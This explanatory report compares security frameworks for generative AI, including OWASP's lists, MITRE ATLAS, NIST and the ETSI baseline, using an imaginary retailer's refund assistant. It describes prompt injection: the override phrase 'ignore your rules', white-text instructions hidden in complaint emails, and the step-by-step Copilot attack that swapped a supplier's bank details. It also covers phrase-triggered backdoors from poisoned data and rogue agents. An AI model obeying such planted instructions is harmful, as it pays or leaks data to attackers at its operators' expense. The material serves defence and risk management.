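# Security standards and frameworks for generative AI, and their use with boards and other non-specialists

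## What is a security framework for generative AI, and what kinds are there?

A security framework for generative AI is a published structure for identifying and managing the security risks of applications that use a generative model, meaning a model that produces text, code, images or actions. Government agencies, standards bodies and groups of practitioners publish these frameworks. A framework may be a list of ten risks or a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives. A "standard" is, more narrowly, a document that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has agreed and issued.

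An organisation that uses one of these documents has a whole application to secure, and the model is only one part of it.

### The parts of a generative AI application

An imaginary retailer has a customer-service assistant that answers questions about orders, reads customers' emails to the support address, and issues refunds of up to £50 without staff involvement. The assistant uses a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. An outside company trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The retailer's software sends text to those servers and gets text back.

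The text given to the model is called the prompt. Its opening part, the system prompt, stays the same for every customer. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines the system prompt as a "predefined input or set of instructions" that guides the model's behaviour. The retailer's version might set a polite tone, restrict the conversation to the shop's own products and state the £50 limit.

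The retrieved documents come next. When a customer emails to ask whether she can return a pair of opened headphones, the retailer's software searches the company's policy documents and copies the relevant passages into the prompt, along with her email. The prompt then contains both policies written by employees and text that anyone with an email address could have sent.

A model on its own only produces text. To issue a refund, it has to write a request in a fixed format, with an order number and an amount. A piece of ordinary code, called a tool, then makes the payment. Tools turn the assistant into an AI agent, a system that takes actions with some autonomy. The retailer then has to worry about bad requests that lose it money as well as bad replies that embarrass it in front of customers.

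The last part is the logs, which record prompts, outputs and tool requests. Staff need them to find out why the assistant took a particular action, such as paying someone £50. The logs also hold customers' names, addresses and complaints, so they need protection too.

Two companies are responsible for all this. ETSI uses "developer" for whoever creates or adapts a model or system, and "system operator" for whoever deploys or maintains it. The model company is a developer. The retailer is both, because it built the assistant and runs it. Using another company's model does not remove the retailer's responsibility, even though the retailer cannot inspect how that company trained it.

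### Why ordinary software security is necessary but not enough

Most of the retailer's assistant is conventional software. The refund code, customer database and staff accounts can all fail in familiar ways, and a thief with an administrator's password needs no knowledge of AI. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a project page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on. ISO takes the same view in ISO/IEC 27090, its guidance on threats to AI systems, published in October 2026. The abstract, reproduced on ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* page, states that "established cybersecurity practices remain essential".

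But an organisation could follow all of those practices and still lose money to a well-written email, because instructions and data reach the model in one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparison with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Programmers can now reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, because the system prompt, the returns policy and the customer's email form a single run of text, and the model predicts what follows it.

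Prompt injection exploits this by using input that makes a model act against its developer's intent. A customer who types "ignore your rules" into the chat window is attempting it directly. In the indirect form, the input is inside a document, email or web page that the model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the screening system to approve it for interview. An attacker could target the retailer by sending an otherwise ordinary complaint that contains an instruction to refund the order, written in white text on a white background. This attack requires neither a stolen password nor a bug in the refund code.

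David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never be able to prevent this completely, because defences such as marking the email as "data" try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't have one. He compares the LLM to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so its owner has to limit the damage and accept some residual risk. If the owner cannot accept that risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice.

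He recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Applied strictly, the rule would eliminate the retailer's refund feature, since customers cannot issue refunds to themselves. To keep the feature, the retailer has to put the limits in ordinary code, which can reject any request above £50 or any second refund on the same order, whatever text the model has produced. If the £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, an attacker's email can lead the model to ignore it.

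David C's case rests mainly on how the models work. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) support it with a small experiment in *STRIDE-AI*. They attacked a test chatbot that processed customer emails, then added defences and attacked it again. The defences greatly reduced the number of successful attacks but did not stop them all. The chatbot used a single small open model in a sandbox, so the result does not show how often attacks succeed against today's best models.

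Another difficulty is that a model's behaviour can vary between runs. If the refund code rejects a £500 request, a tester can expect it to reject the next one. A model usually picks among several likely continuations with an element of chance, so the same email can produce a refusal in one run and a refund in another. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran every attack three times for this reason. Test results for a model are therefore rates, and even if the failure rate is low, an attacker who can send the email a thousand times may still succeed. The model company may also replace the model with a new version. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

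Generative AI systems also have assets that an ordinary inventory of servers and databases would miss. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its outputs, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. Training data also needs protection, because an attacker can insert malicious material into it before training (data poisoning) or work out sensitive facts about it afterwards from the model's outputs (model inversion). ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

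These are mostly the model company's concerns unless the retailer trains the model further on its own archive of customer emails. A stranger might then be able to extract parts of those emails by questioning the model. The retailer also has assets that look harmless, such as its returns policy, but anyone who can edit that policy can change what the assistant pays out.

### Six kinds of document

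The published frameworks do different jobs, and the retailer's refund problem looks different in each.

A list of risks names and briefly explains the most serious things that can go wrong. OWASP (2026), a non-profit community of software-security practitioners, publishes the best-known example, the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. A developer at the retailer who has never heard of prompt injection can learn about it from this list in an afternoon.

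A catalogue of attacks records the methods that attackers use. The standard example is *ATLAS* (2026), from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE draws its entries from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission. The retailer's security staff could use it to plan test attacks on their own assistant. NIST maintains a more academic classification of attacks, and on 9 November it released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents (NIST, 2026). The draft uses "super intelligence" and "SI" for what it previously called "AI". NIST explains on the page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use the new terms.

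Baseline requirements, such as the ETSI standard, set out the minimum that any organisation should do. One ETSI provision applies directly to the refund tool: an AI system should get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

A control catalogue is longer than a baseline. It lists controls, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk. An organisation picks the controls that suit its role and systems, whereas it is supposed to meet the whole of a baseline. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) presents a catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. NIST has a much older general catalogue, SP 800-53, and is still developing the versions for AI.

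A management-system standard covers the organisation rather than the application, including who is responsible for AI, how they assess risks and how often they review their decisions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard of this kind for AI. At the retailer, it would cover whether somebody had the authority to approve a refund tool and whether anyone reviewed the tool a year later.

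Finally, a risk-management framework offers a method for deciding which risks matter and what to do about them. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. In July 2024 it added a profile for generative AI. A profile is a version of a general framework for one technology or sector. Managers would use this kind of document to decide whether £50 is a sensible limit.

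These types overlap. OWASP's list includes suggested remedies, and ETSI cites both OWASP and ATLAS for many of its principles. Bregkou groups ISO/IEC 42001 with "security control & testing frameworks" in one passage and describes it as a management-system standard in another. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz criticize ATLAS for having no steps for carrying out an assessment and NIST's framework for prescribing too little. They have a reason to find gaps, because they are introducing their own framework that combines the others. The gaps are real, but a catalogue of attacks like ATLAS shouldn't be faulted for lacking an assessment procedure.

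### Voluntary guidance, certifiable standards and binding law

Anyone can publish voluntary guidance. OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance are private non-profits. NIST is part of the US government, so some readers take its framework for regulation, but NIST intends it for voluntary use, and a company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so. Many provisions of the ETSI standard contain the word "shall", but by itself that word binds only organisations that claim to meet the standard or have promised a customer to meet it.

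A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside auditor can check. Certification is the auditor's written statement that an organisation or product meets them. ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote ISO/IEC 42001 but leave the auditing to others. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years with a surveillance audit each year. Certification is voluntary, though a large customer may insist on it. Not every ISO document leads to a certificate. ISO/IEC 27090, for example, offers guidance and has no requirements to audit against. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a certification scheme for its own catalogue, although it is not a formal standards body.

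Binding law comes from legislatures. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, based on what each system is for. Its requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, include cybersecurity. A shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Consultants often set NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act side by side in a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one document to those of another. Dhiman accepts that such tables are useful but objects that they make the three look interchangeable. The three differ in legal status and in what they apply to. NIST's framework applies to the process of managing risk, ISO/IEC 42001 to the organisation's management system, and the Act to the AI system and the companies responsible for it. A retailer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers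 how it runs its AI work, so it doesn't show that a particular product complies with the Act.

### Security frameworks and wider governance frameworks

Those same three documents are governance frameworks, which cover security among other subjects. NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, as Dhiman recounts, including "secure and resilient", fairness, privacy and transparency. If the retailer's assistant refused refunds more often to customers who write in imperfect English, that would be a governance failure without an attacker, and a pure security document such as ATLAS would be little help.

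Conversely, a company that adopted only a governance framework, assuming that it covered security, would still have a good deal left to do, and this problem is easier to overlook. Bregkou compared the Cloud Security Alliance's 247 control objectives with NIST's framework and its generative AI profile, and found that the NIST documents fully covered only 18 and did not cover 110 at all. The Alliance was measuring another organisation's documents against its own list, so the figures don't measure overall quality. Bregkou attributes the gap to NIST's choice to cover matters such as data centre security in its other publications.

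| Type of document | Question it helps answer | Main reader | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks, such as OWASP's | What is most likely to go badly wrong? | Developers, architects and security teams | Voluntary |
| Catalogue of attacks, such as MITRE's | How would an attacker do it? | Security analysts and testers | Voluntary |
| Baseline requirements, such as ETSI's | What is the least we should do? | Developers and system operators | Voluntary standard, unless a contract or law requires it |
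| Control catalogue, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's | Which measures would reduce this risk? | Security and compliance staff, auditors | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| Management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Who is responsible, and how do they keep watch? | Senior managers and compliance staff | Voluntary, certifiable |
| Risk-management framework, such as NIST's | Which risks matter to us, and what will we do about them? | Executives and risk managers | Voluntary, no certification |
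| Law, such as the EU AI Act | What must we do? | Companies that supply or use AI systems, and their lawyers | Binding |

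## How are the lists of AI risks and attacks made, and what do their rankings mean?

The third edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications came out on 3 August 2026. Earlier editions ranked the risks by practitioners' judgement alone, but for this one the project also counted recorded incidents. Prompt injection ranked first in the practitioners' judgement but twelfth by incident count.

### The ten entries

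Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list. The 2026 entry covers more than typed text. Instructions can also be hidden in images, audio tracks and an agent's stored memory, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), an article from a company that sells AI testing tools. An instruction that gets into memory can affect every later session that reads it. For the retailer, this might mean refunding a thief. OWASP's main advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

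The second entry is sensitive information disclosure, in which confidential data leaks through an unapproved channel. The obvious channel is the assistant's reply, where one customer might see another's address. Respan also mentions logs, the details a model passes to its tools, and the timing of its responses. The remedy is to apply the same redaction rules to all these channels.

The third risk, excessive agency, means that an application gives the model more power than its job requires. For example, a tool that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send from it, and a database account that only needs to look up orders may also be able to delete them. A large payment may go out without anyone confirming it. Any strange output can then do real damage, whether or not an attacker caused it. The main mitigation is to give each tool the least access it needs and to have ordinary code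 check important requests just before they run. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led the list, also wants human approval for anything hard to reverse. She notes that Wilson works for a security company.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disagrees that agency is the problem. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own flaws, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. That might be true of a system whose job is to repair software, but it doesn't apply to the retailer's assistant, because the power to issue larger refunds would not help it repair itself.

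The fourth entry, supply chain, covers anything a developer takes from other people, including models, training data and adapters, which are small files that change how a model behaves. An attacker who replaces one of these files can compromise every application that loads it. A model's documentation describes its origin but doesn't prove it, so developers should check digital signatures and file hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file.

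Data and model poisoning, ranked fifth, covers the documents a model retrieves as well as its training data. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Routine tests will probably miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. OWASP's 2025 edition recommended recording where data came from and every change to it, which at least makes bad material traceable.

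Unbounded consumption, ranked sixth, is a failure to limit how much computing a user can trigger. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. An attacker can use this to run up a company's bill, and an agent stuck in a loop can do the same by accident. Limiting the number of requests helps little if each one is expensive, so the application also needs a hard spending limit.

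Misinformation, ranked seventh, doesn't require an attacker. The model produces something false but plausible, and a person or a program acts on it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw. OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

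The eighth entry, hidden context exposure, had the narrower name "system prompt leakage" in 2025. It now covers everything an application gives the model but doesn't show the user, such as tool descriptions and internal policies. A thief who learns the exact format of the retailer's refund requests can write a more effective email. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, relays advice that developers should assume people can discover this text and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

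The ninth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, concerns the search that finds documents for the model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and the software finds relevant passages by comparing these lists. If several companies keep their documents in one shared store, an attacker at one company may be able to infer what another's documents contain. The search itself therefore has to return only what the person asking is allowed to see.

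The last entry is improper output handling, in which an application passes the model's output to another program without checking it. If the retailer's website displays a reply that contains a script, the customer's browser may run the script. Developers should check a model's output as carefully as they would check text typed by a stranger.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The project collected 7,714 incident records. Wilson told ReversingLabs that it then built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories, and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. That left out 1,075, or about 14%. The incident evidence counts for a quarter of the final ranking and the practitioners' vote for three-quarters. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they thought one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn a consensus.

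The word "incident" describes many of these records only loosely. They came from four public sources, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026), a post from the firm of Rock Lambros, the list's other co-leader. Three of the sources (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) catalogue software flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects reports of harm and controversy involving AI. A bug that a researcher found and the vendor fixed the same week can therefore count as an incident, as can a case in which somebody lost money.

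It is also unclear how many people voted. Invicti describes the vote as the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, while RockCyber says roughly 29 people answered the survey. Both could be right if hundreds of people helped write the document and only a few dozen answered the survey. But if three-quarters of the ranking depends on roughly 29 people, a few different answers could change the order of entries with similar scores.

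As an invented example of the blend, suppose that each category gets one score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents, and that the final score is 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents. OWASP's actual scores and scale may be quite different.

| Category (invented scores) | Votes | Incidents | Final score, 75/25 | Final score, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 96 | 12 | 75 | 54 |
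| Sensitive information disclosure | 76 | 64 | 73 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 28 | 88 | 43 | 58 |

Prompt injection ranks first despite having by far the fewest incidents. Votes count three times as much as incidents, so one category outranks another if its lead in votes is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. Prompt injection leads sensitive information disclosure by 20 points in votes and trails it by 52 in incidents, and a third of 52 is about 17. With equal weights, prompt injection would rank last of the three. The choice of weights can therefore determine which risk comes first, and OWASP chose them out of caution, without a measurement showing that votes are three times as informative as incidents.

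The actual positions changed as follows.

| Entry | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | none |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
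| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose one place further than excessive agency, although Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb on the list. Excessive agency probably got the attention because the votes and the incidents both supported its rise, and because so many companies are now deploying agents.

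A fall in the ranking doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened the entry to include insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, described the drop to ReversingLabs as "a relative move on a crowded list". The reshuffle also makes an audit finding ambiguous if it cites LLM06 without the year, because that code meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption.

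### Why does prompt injection have so few recorded incidents?

Prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, and the count understates the risk.

This explanation is plausible, since defences greatly reduced the number of successful attacks in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's small experiment. But it doesn't fit all the evidence well. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high on both votes and incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the low count would have to be due to the limits that companies build around models, not to better models.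 The explanation also needs separate evidence, because a high count would have confirmed that prompt injection deserves first place, and OWASP interprets a low count as consistent with first place too.

RockCyber offers a different explanation, which is notable because Lambros co-led the list. It argues that the databases miss prompt injections because they are designed to record a different kind of problem. A CVE record describes a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. Prompt injection usually has no faulty version or patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken.

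Labelling could also hide some cases of prompt injection, because prompt injection is a cause, while several of the other categories are results. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker's email make the assistant leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. EchoLeak got a CVE record, so the databases can include prompt injections. But Microsoft titled it an "information disclosure" vulnerability, and a classifier that has to pick one category could reasonably file it under the second entry on OWASP's list rather than under prompt injection.

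Some victims may never notice an attack. RockCyber points out that a model following a planted instruction produces text as fluent as that of a model working properly, so it doesn't trigger alarms designed to catch errors and crashes. The voters may also be wrong to rank prompt injection first. It is the most famous weakness of LLMs, many of the people who discuss it sell defences against it, and practitioners may put it first partly because it was first last time.

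Better data could separate these explanations. The most useful would be a count of attempted injections at a fixed group of companies and the outcome of each. If OWASP is right, there should be many attempts and few successes, with more successes at companies with weak defences. If attempts are rare, or the successful ones do little harm, the voters have overrated the risk. To test the labelling explanation, two reviewers could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and note the cause and the result of each separately. Insurance claims and the private files of incident-response firms would show whether injections are happening but going unpublished. To estimate how many attacks go unnoticed, companies could plant harmless injections in their own systems and count how many their staff catch.

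Europe's new reporting rules are unlikely to provide much of this. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but Constantin notes that the rules cover products, not how a company deploys an agent.

The votes and incidents can't settle the matter. RockCyber reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be moderate or no better than chance.

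Misinformation has the opposite gap, with voters ranking it near the bottom and the incident count placing it near the top. OWASP treats this as a warning that practitioners underestimate the risk. So OWASP discounts the incident data when it ranks a risk lower than the vote does, but takes the data seriously when it ranks a risk higher. That is defensible, since public databases surely omit more real incidents than they include false ones. But the databases could also over-represent misinformation, because newspapers report on lawyers who cite court cases that a chatbot made up, but often miss a quiet theft of data.

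RockCyber advises companies to spend first on the risks where votes and incidents agree, and then to give their own data more weight than any published list. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency and that companies should therefore start there. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has an interest in the answer. Still, limits on what the model can reach would help the retailer whether prompt injection belongs first or twelfth, and would also reduce the damage from mistakes the model makes without being attacked.

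### The separate list for agents

The LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications also applies once the model can use tools, keep memories between sessions and trigger further events. OWASP (2025) released the agentic list in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The retailer's assistant falls under both lists because it answers questions and pays out money.

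The agentic list begins with agent goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, as in EchoLeak. The second entry is tool misuse, where an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, and the third is identity and privilege abuse, where it acts with access it should not have. The fourth, fifth and sixth are supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, and the poisoning of an agent's memory or context.

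The remaining four have less in common with the LLM list. Insecure communication between agents would matter if the retailer had one agent to approve refunds and another to pay them, because an attacker could forge a message from the first to the second. A cascading failure occurs when one agent's mistake spreads through the others. Human-agent trust exploitation takes advantage of people's tendency to believe a machine that sounds confident. It can weaken human approval as a safeguard, since an employee who sees 200 well-argued refund requests a day may stop reading them. The last entry is rogue agents, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents whose actions conflict with their original purpose.

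This list gives developers and security teams terms for failures that a simple chatbot cannot have. Its order reflects expert judgement, and it came out before OWASP began weighing incidents. OWASP (2025) linked the entries to real events in its launch post, but these examples show only that the failures can happen, not that the first entry is more common or more harmful than the tenth. To use the list, readers also need to know which agents the company has and what they can access, which a threat model has to supply.

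### MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack steps

OWASP gives prompt injection a single entry. MITRE's ATLAS breaks an attack into the steps the attacker takes, following the pattern of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic in ATLAS is something the attacker wants at one stage, such as getting information about the target or avoiding detection. A technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has its own page, with links to mitigations and to case studies of its use.

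The page for LLM prompt injection lists it under the tactic "execution", because it gets the attacker's instructions to run, and distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In one case study, a 2024 exercise, researchers at Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot. They wanted a user who asked it for a supplier's bank details to receive the attacker's instead.

The researchers exploited the fact that Copilot searches a user's incoming email when it answers questions. Finding out what a system searches is reconnaissance. They then wrote an email that would match a question about the supplier's bank account, which ATLAS classes as resource development. Once delivered, the email stayed among the material Copilot could search, which is persistence. When the user asked the question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. This is the indirect prompt injection. The instructions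 also made Copilot cite a trustworthy-looking document as its source, a form of defence evasion. The impact would have been a payment to the wrong account.

Breaking the attack down like this shows a defender several places to stop it. The mitigations that ATLAS links to prompt injection include guardrails that filter the model's inputs and outputs, and logs of both. Another mitigation in the catalogue restricts an agent's use of tools once it has read untrusted data. This would suit the retailer, whose assistant reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds. In the Copilot case, a rule that staff must telephone a supplier to confirm new bank details would have stopped the attack even if every technical defence had failed.

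ATLAS is most useful to people who plan tests or investigate attacks. It has no ranking, and a technique's presence in it doesn't show how often attackers use it. Many of the case studies, including the Copilot one, come from researchers rather than criminals, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is common. ATLAS is also little help if the retailer's assistant invents a 60-day return policy and pays refunds under it, because that failure involves no attack steps.

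### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's AI 100-2, published in March 2025, classifies and defines attacks on machine learning and surveys the research on them. It focuses more on the type of attack than on the order of an attacker's steps. Much of it covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, such as a program that recognises road signs. The classes of attack on these systems are evasion (altering an input so that the system gets it wrong), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, the main classes are supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

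NIST also sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker can control and already knows. The complaint with hidden white text that an attacker might send to the retailer is an indirect prompt injection, which occurs after the model is deployed. The attacker's goal is what NIST calls an integrity violation, because the attack makes the system do something other than its job. The attacker has "resource control", meaning control over something the model will read, and needs no access to the model's weights or training data.

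These distinctions affect which defences are worth considering. Cleaning the training data would not stop this email, because the attacker never touched that data. Stopping the assistant from reading email would remove this route, but customers would lose a feature they use. NIST concludes that current mitigations don't fully protect against indirect injection, and suggests designing applications on the assumption that it is possible wherever a model reads untrusted sources. For example, it suggests using several models with different permissions, so that the model that reads the email can't make payments.

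The taxonomy is mainly for researchers and people who write other standards, who need terms such as "poisoning" to mean the same thing in every document. It doesn't estimate how often attacks happen or rank them by harm, and it omits ordinary weaknesses such as a stolen administrator's password. The 2025 edition covers agents only briefly, which the November 2026 draft is meant to correct.

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 LLM list helps readers move between these documents. According to Invicti, it maps the list's ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, the agentic list and the Cloud Security Alliance's control catalogue. NIST's AI 100-2 is not one of the nine, so anyone who wants to use its attack terms with OWASP's list has to match them by hand.

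## What do the ETSI and NIST documents ask an organisation to do?

OWASP's lists, ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy describe what can go wrong with an AI application. The main public sources on what to do about it are ETSI's baseline standard, which sets out its requirements in 16 pages, and five NIST documents and projects. Two of the five are unfinished, and the draft of one is already nearly 100 pages long.

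### How a British code became a European standard

The ETSI standard, EN 304 223, grew out of British guidance. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The UK government used these guidelines as a starting point for its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code for organisations that build or run AI systems.

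The UK government consulted on its plan between May and August 2024. 80% of respondents endorsed it, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer a consultation on AI security mostly care about the subject already, so the figures suggest that specialists found the Code acceptable, but they are not evidence that it reduces attacks. In response to the replies, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life and two groups, "data custodians" and "affected entities".

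The government then took the Code to ETSI, one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations. ETSI published a version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

ETSI's guide to implementing the standard has a similar history. The UK government commissioned the original from John Sotiropoulos of the software company Kainos. The Code's landing page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (UK government, 2025), describes him as a co-lead of OWASP's LLM list, so the ETSI guide and the OWASP list are not independent sources when they recommend the same measure.

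The government also promised to update its own Code to mirror the ETSI standard. In January, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), a news item from techUK, the UK technology trade association, reported that this would happen "soon". By May 2026 the Code's page still gave 31 January 2025 as its only date and listed no revision. The delay makes little practical difference, because ETSI kept almost all of the Code's wording. One of the few changes is that ETSI's "system operator" includes whoever maintains a system as well as whoever deploys it. A British company might still prefer the ETSI text, because suppliers and customers abroad are more likely to recognise it.

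### Thirteen principles and 72 provisions

ETSI arranges its 13 principles by the phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | An example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Decide whether the assistant should issue refunds at all |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Attack the assistant before customers can use it |
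| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Tell customers what happens to their emails |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Look for unusual patterns of refunds |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Delete the stored emails when the assistant closes |

Nine of the 13 principles belong to the two phases before launch, when changes are cheapest. The maintenance phase has only eight provisions, although an assistant may run for years on a model that its supplier replaces every few months. Some earlier duties, such as keeping an inventory, continue after launch.

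Most of the duties fall on developers and system operators, and the retailer is both. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. At the retailer, these would be the teams responsible for the customer database and the returns policy. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI's definition of affected entities is puzzling because it covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. It presumably means those that a system affects indirectly, such as a customer who never uses the assistant but waits longer for a refund because staff are repairing the damage from an attack on it.

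The principles include 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation that an organisation may decline.

Some important measures are only recommendations. The baseline recommends independent security testers, for example, but an organisation can meet it with tests by its own staff. The baseline also recommends building in ways for people to oversee the system. If the organisation counts on that oversight to reduce a risk, it is required to provide technical measures to support it. If the retailer's employees had to approve large refunds, they would need to see the original email and the order history as well as the model's summary.

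### Four provisions applied to the refund assistant

ETSI requires developers, data custodians and system operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. The retailer's ordinary inventory would list the servers, the customer database and the refund code. To cover the assistant, it also needs to list the model and its version, the system prompt, the returns policy, the search index built from that policy, and the logs.

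The inventory is most useful when it records how assets connect. If it records that text from the support inbox reaches the model and that the model can call the refund tool, readers can see how a malicious email could lead to a refund. That risk is easy to miss when the inbox and the tool are only listed separately. ETSI also requires version control for these assets, and recommends that operators be able to return to a "known good state". For example, if someone altered the returns policy, the retailer would need a copy of the earlier version to restore it.

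Two provisions cover prompts, one as a requirement and the other as a recommendation. Under the principle on design, developers shall keep an audit trail that covers how they operate and manage the system's models, datasets and prompts. Under the principle on documentation, they should log changes to system prompts and other settings. Managing a prompt over its lifetime seems to require recording changes to it, so assessors might disagree about whether the log is compulsory.

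The retailer should keep the log either way. Suppose an employee rewrites the system prompt to make the assistant sound friendlier and accidentally deletes the sentence that restricts it to the shop's own products. A month later, the assistant is giving customers advice about other companies' goods. A dated record of the old text, the new text and the reason for the change would let staff find the cause in minutes, when they might otherwise blame the model provider.

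Developers must put every model, application and system through a security assessment before releasing it. System operators must test again before deployment, with the developers' help, and both must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The retailer therefore can't rely on the model company's published results alone.

But the ETSI standard doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what result is good enough. The number of attempts matters a great deal when a model's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the retailer sends 20 malicious emails and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence, the test can't rule out a success rate of about one in seven. After 300 failures in a row, the same calculation gives an upper limit of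 about 1%. Both limits assume that the attempts are independent and that the test emails resemble the ones a real attacker would write. The retailer could meet the testing provision with either test, although the 20-email test would tell it very little.

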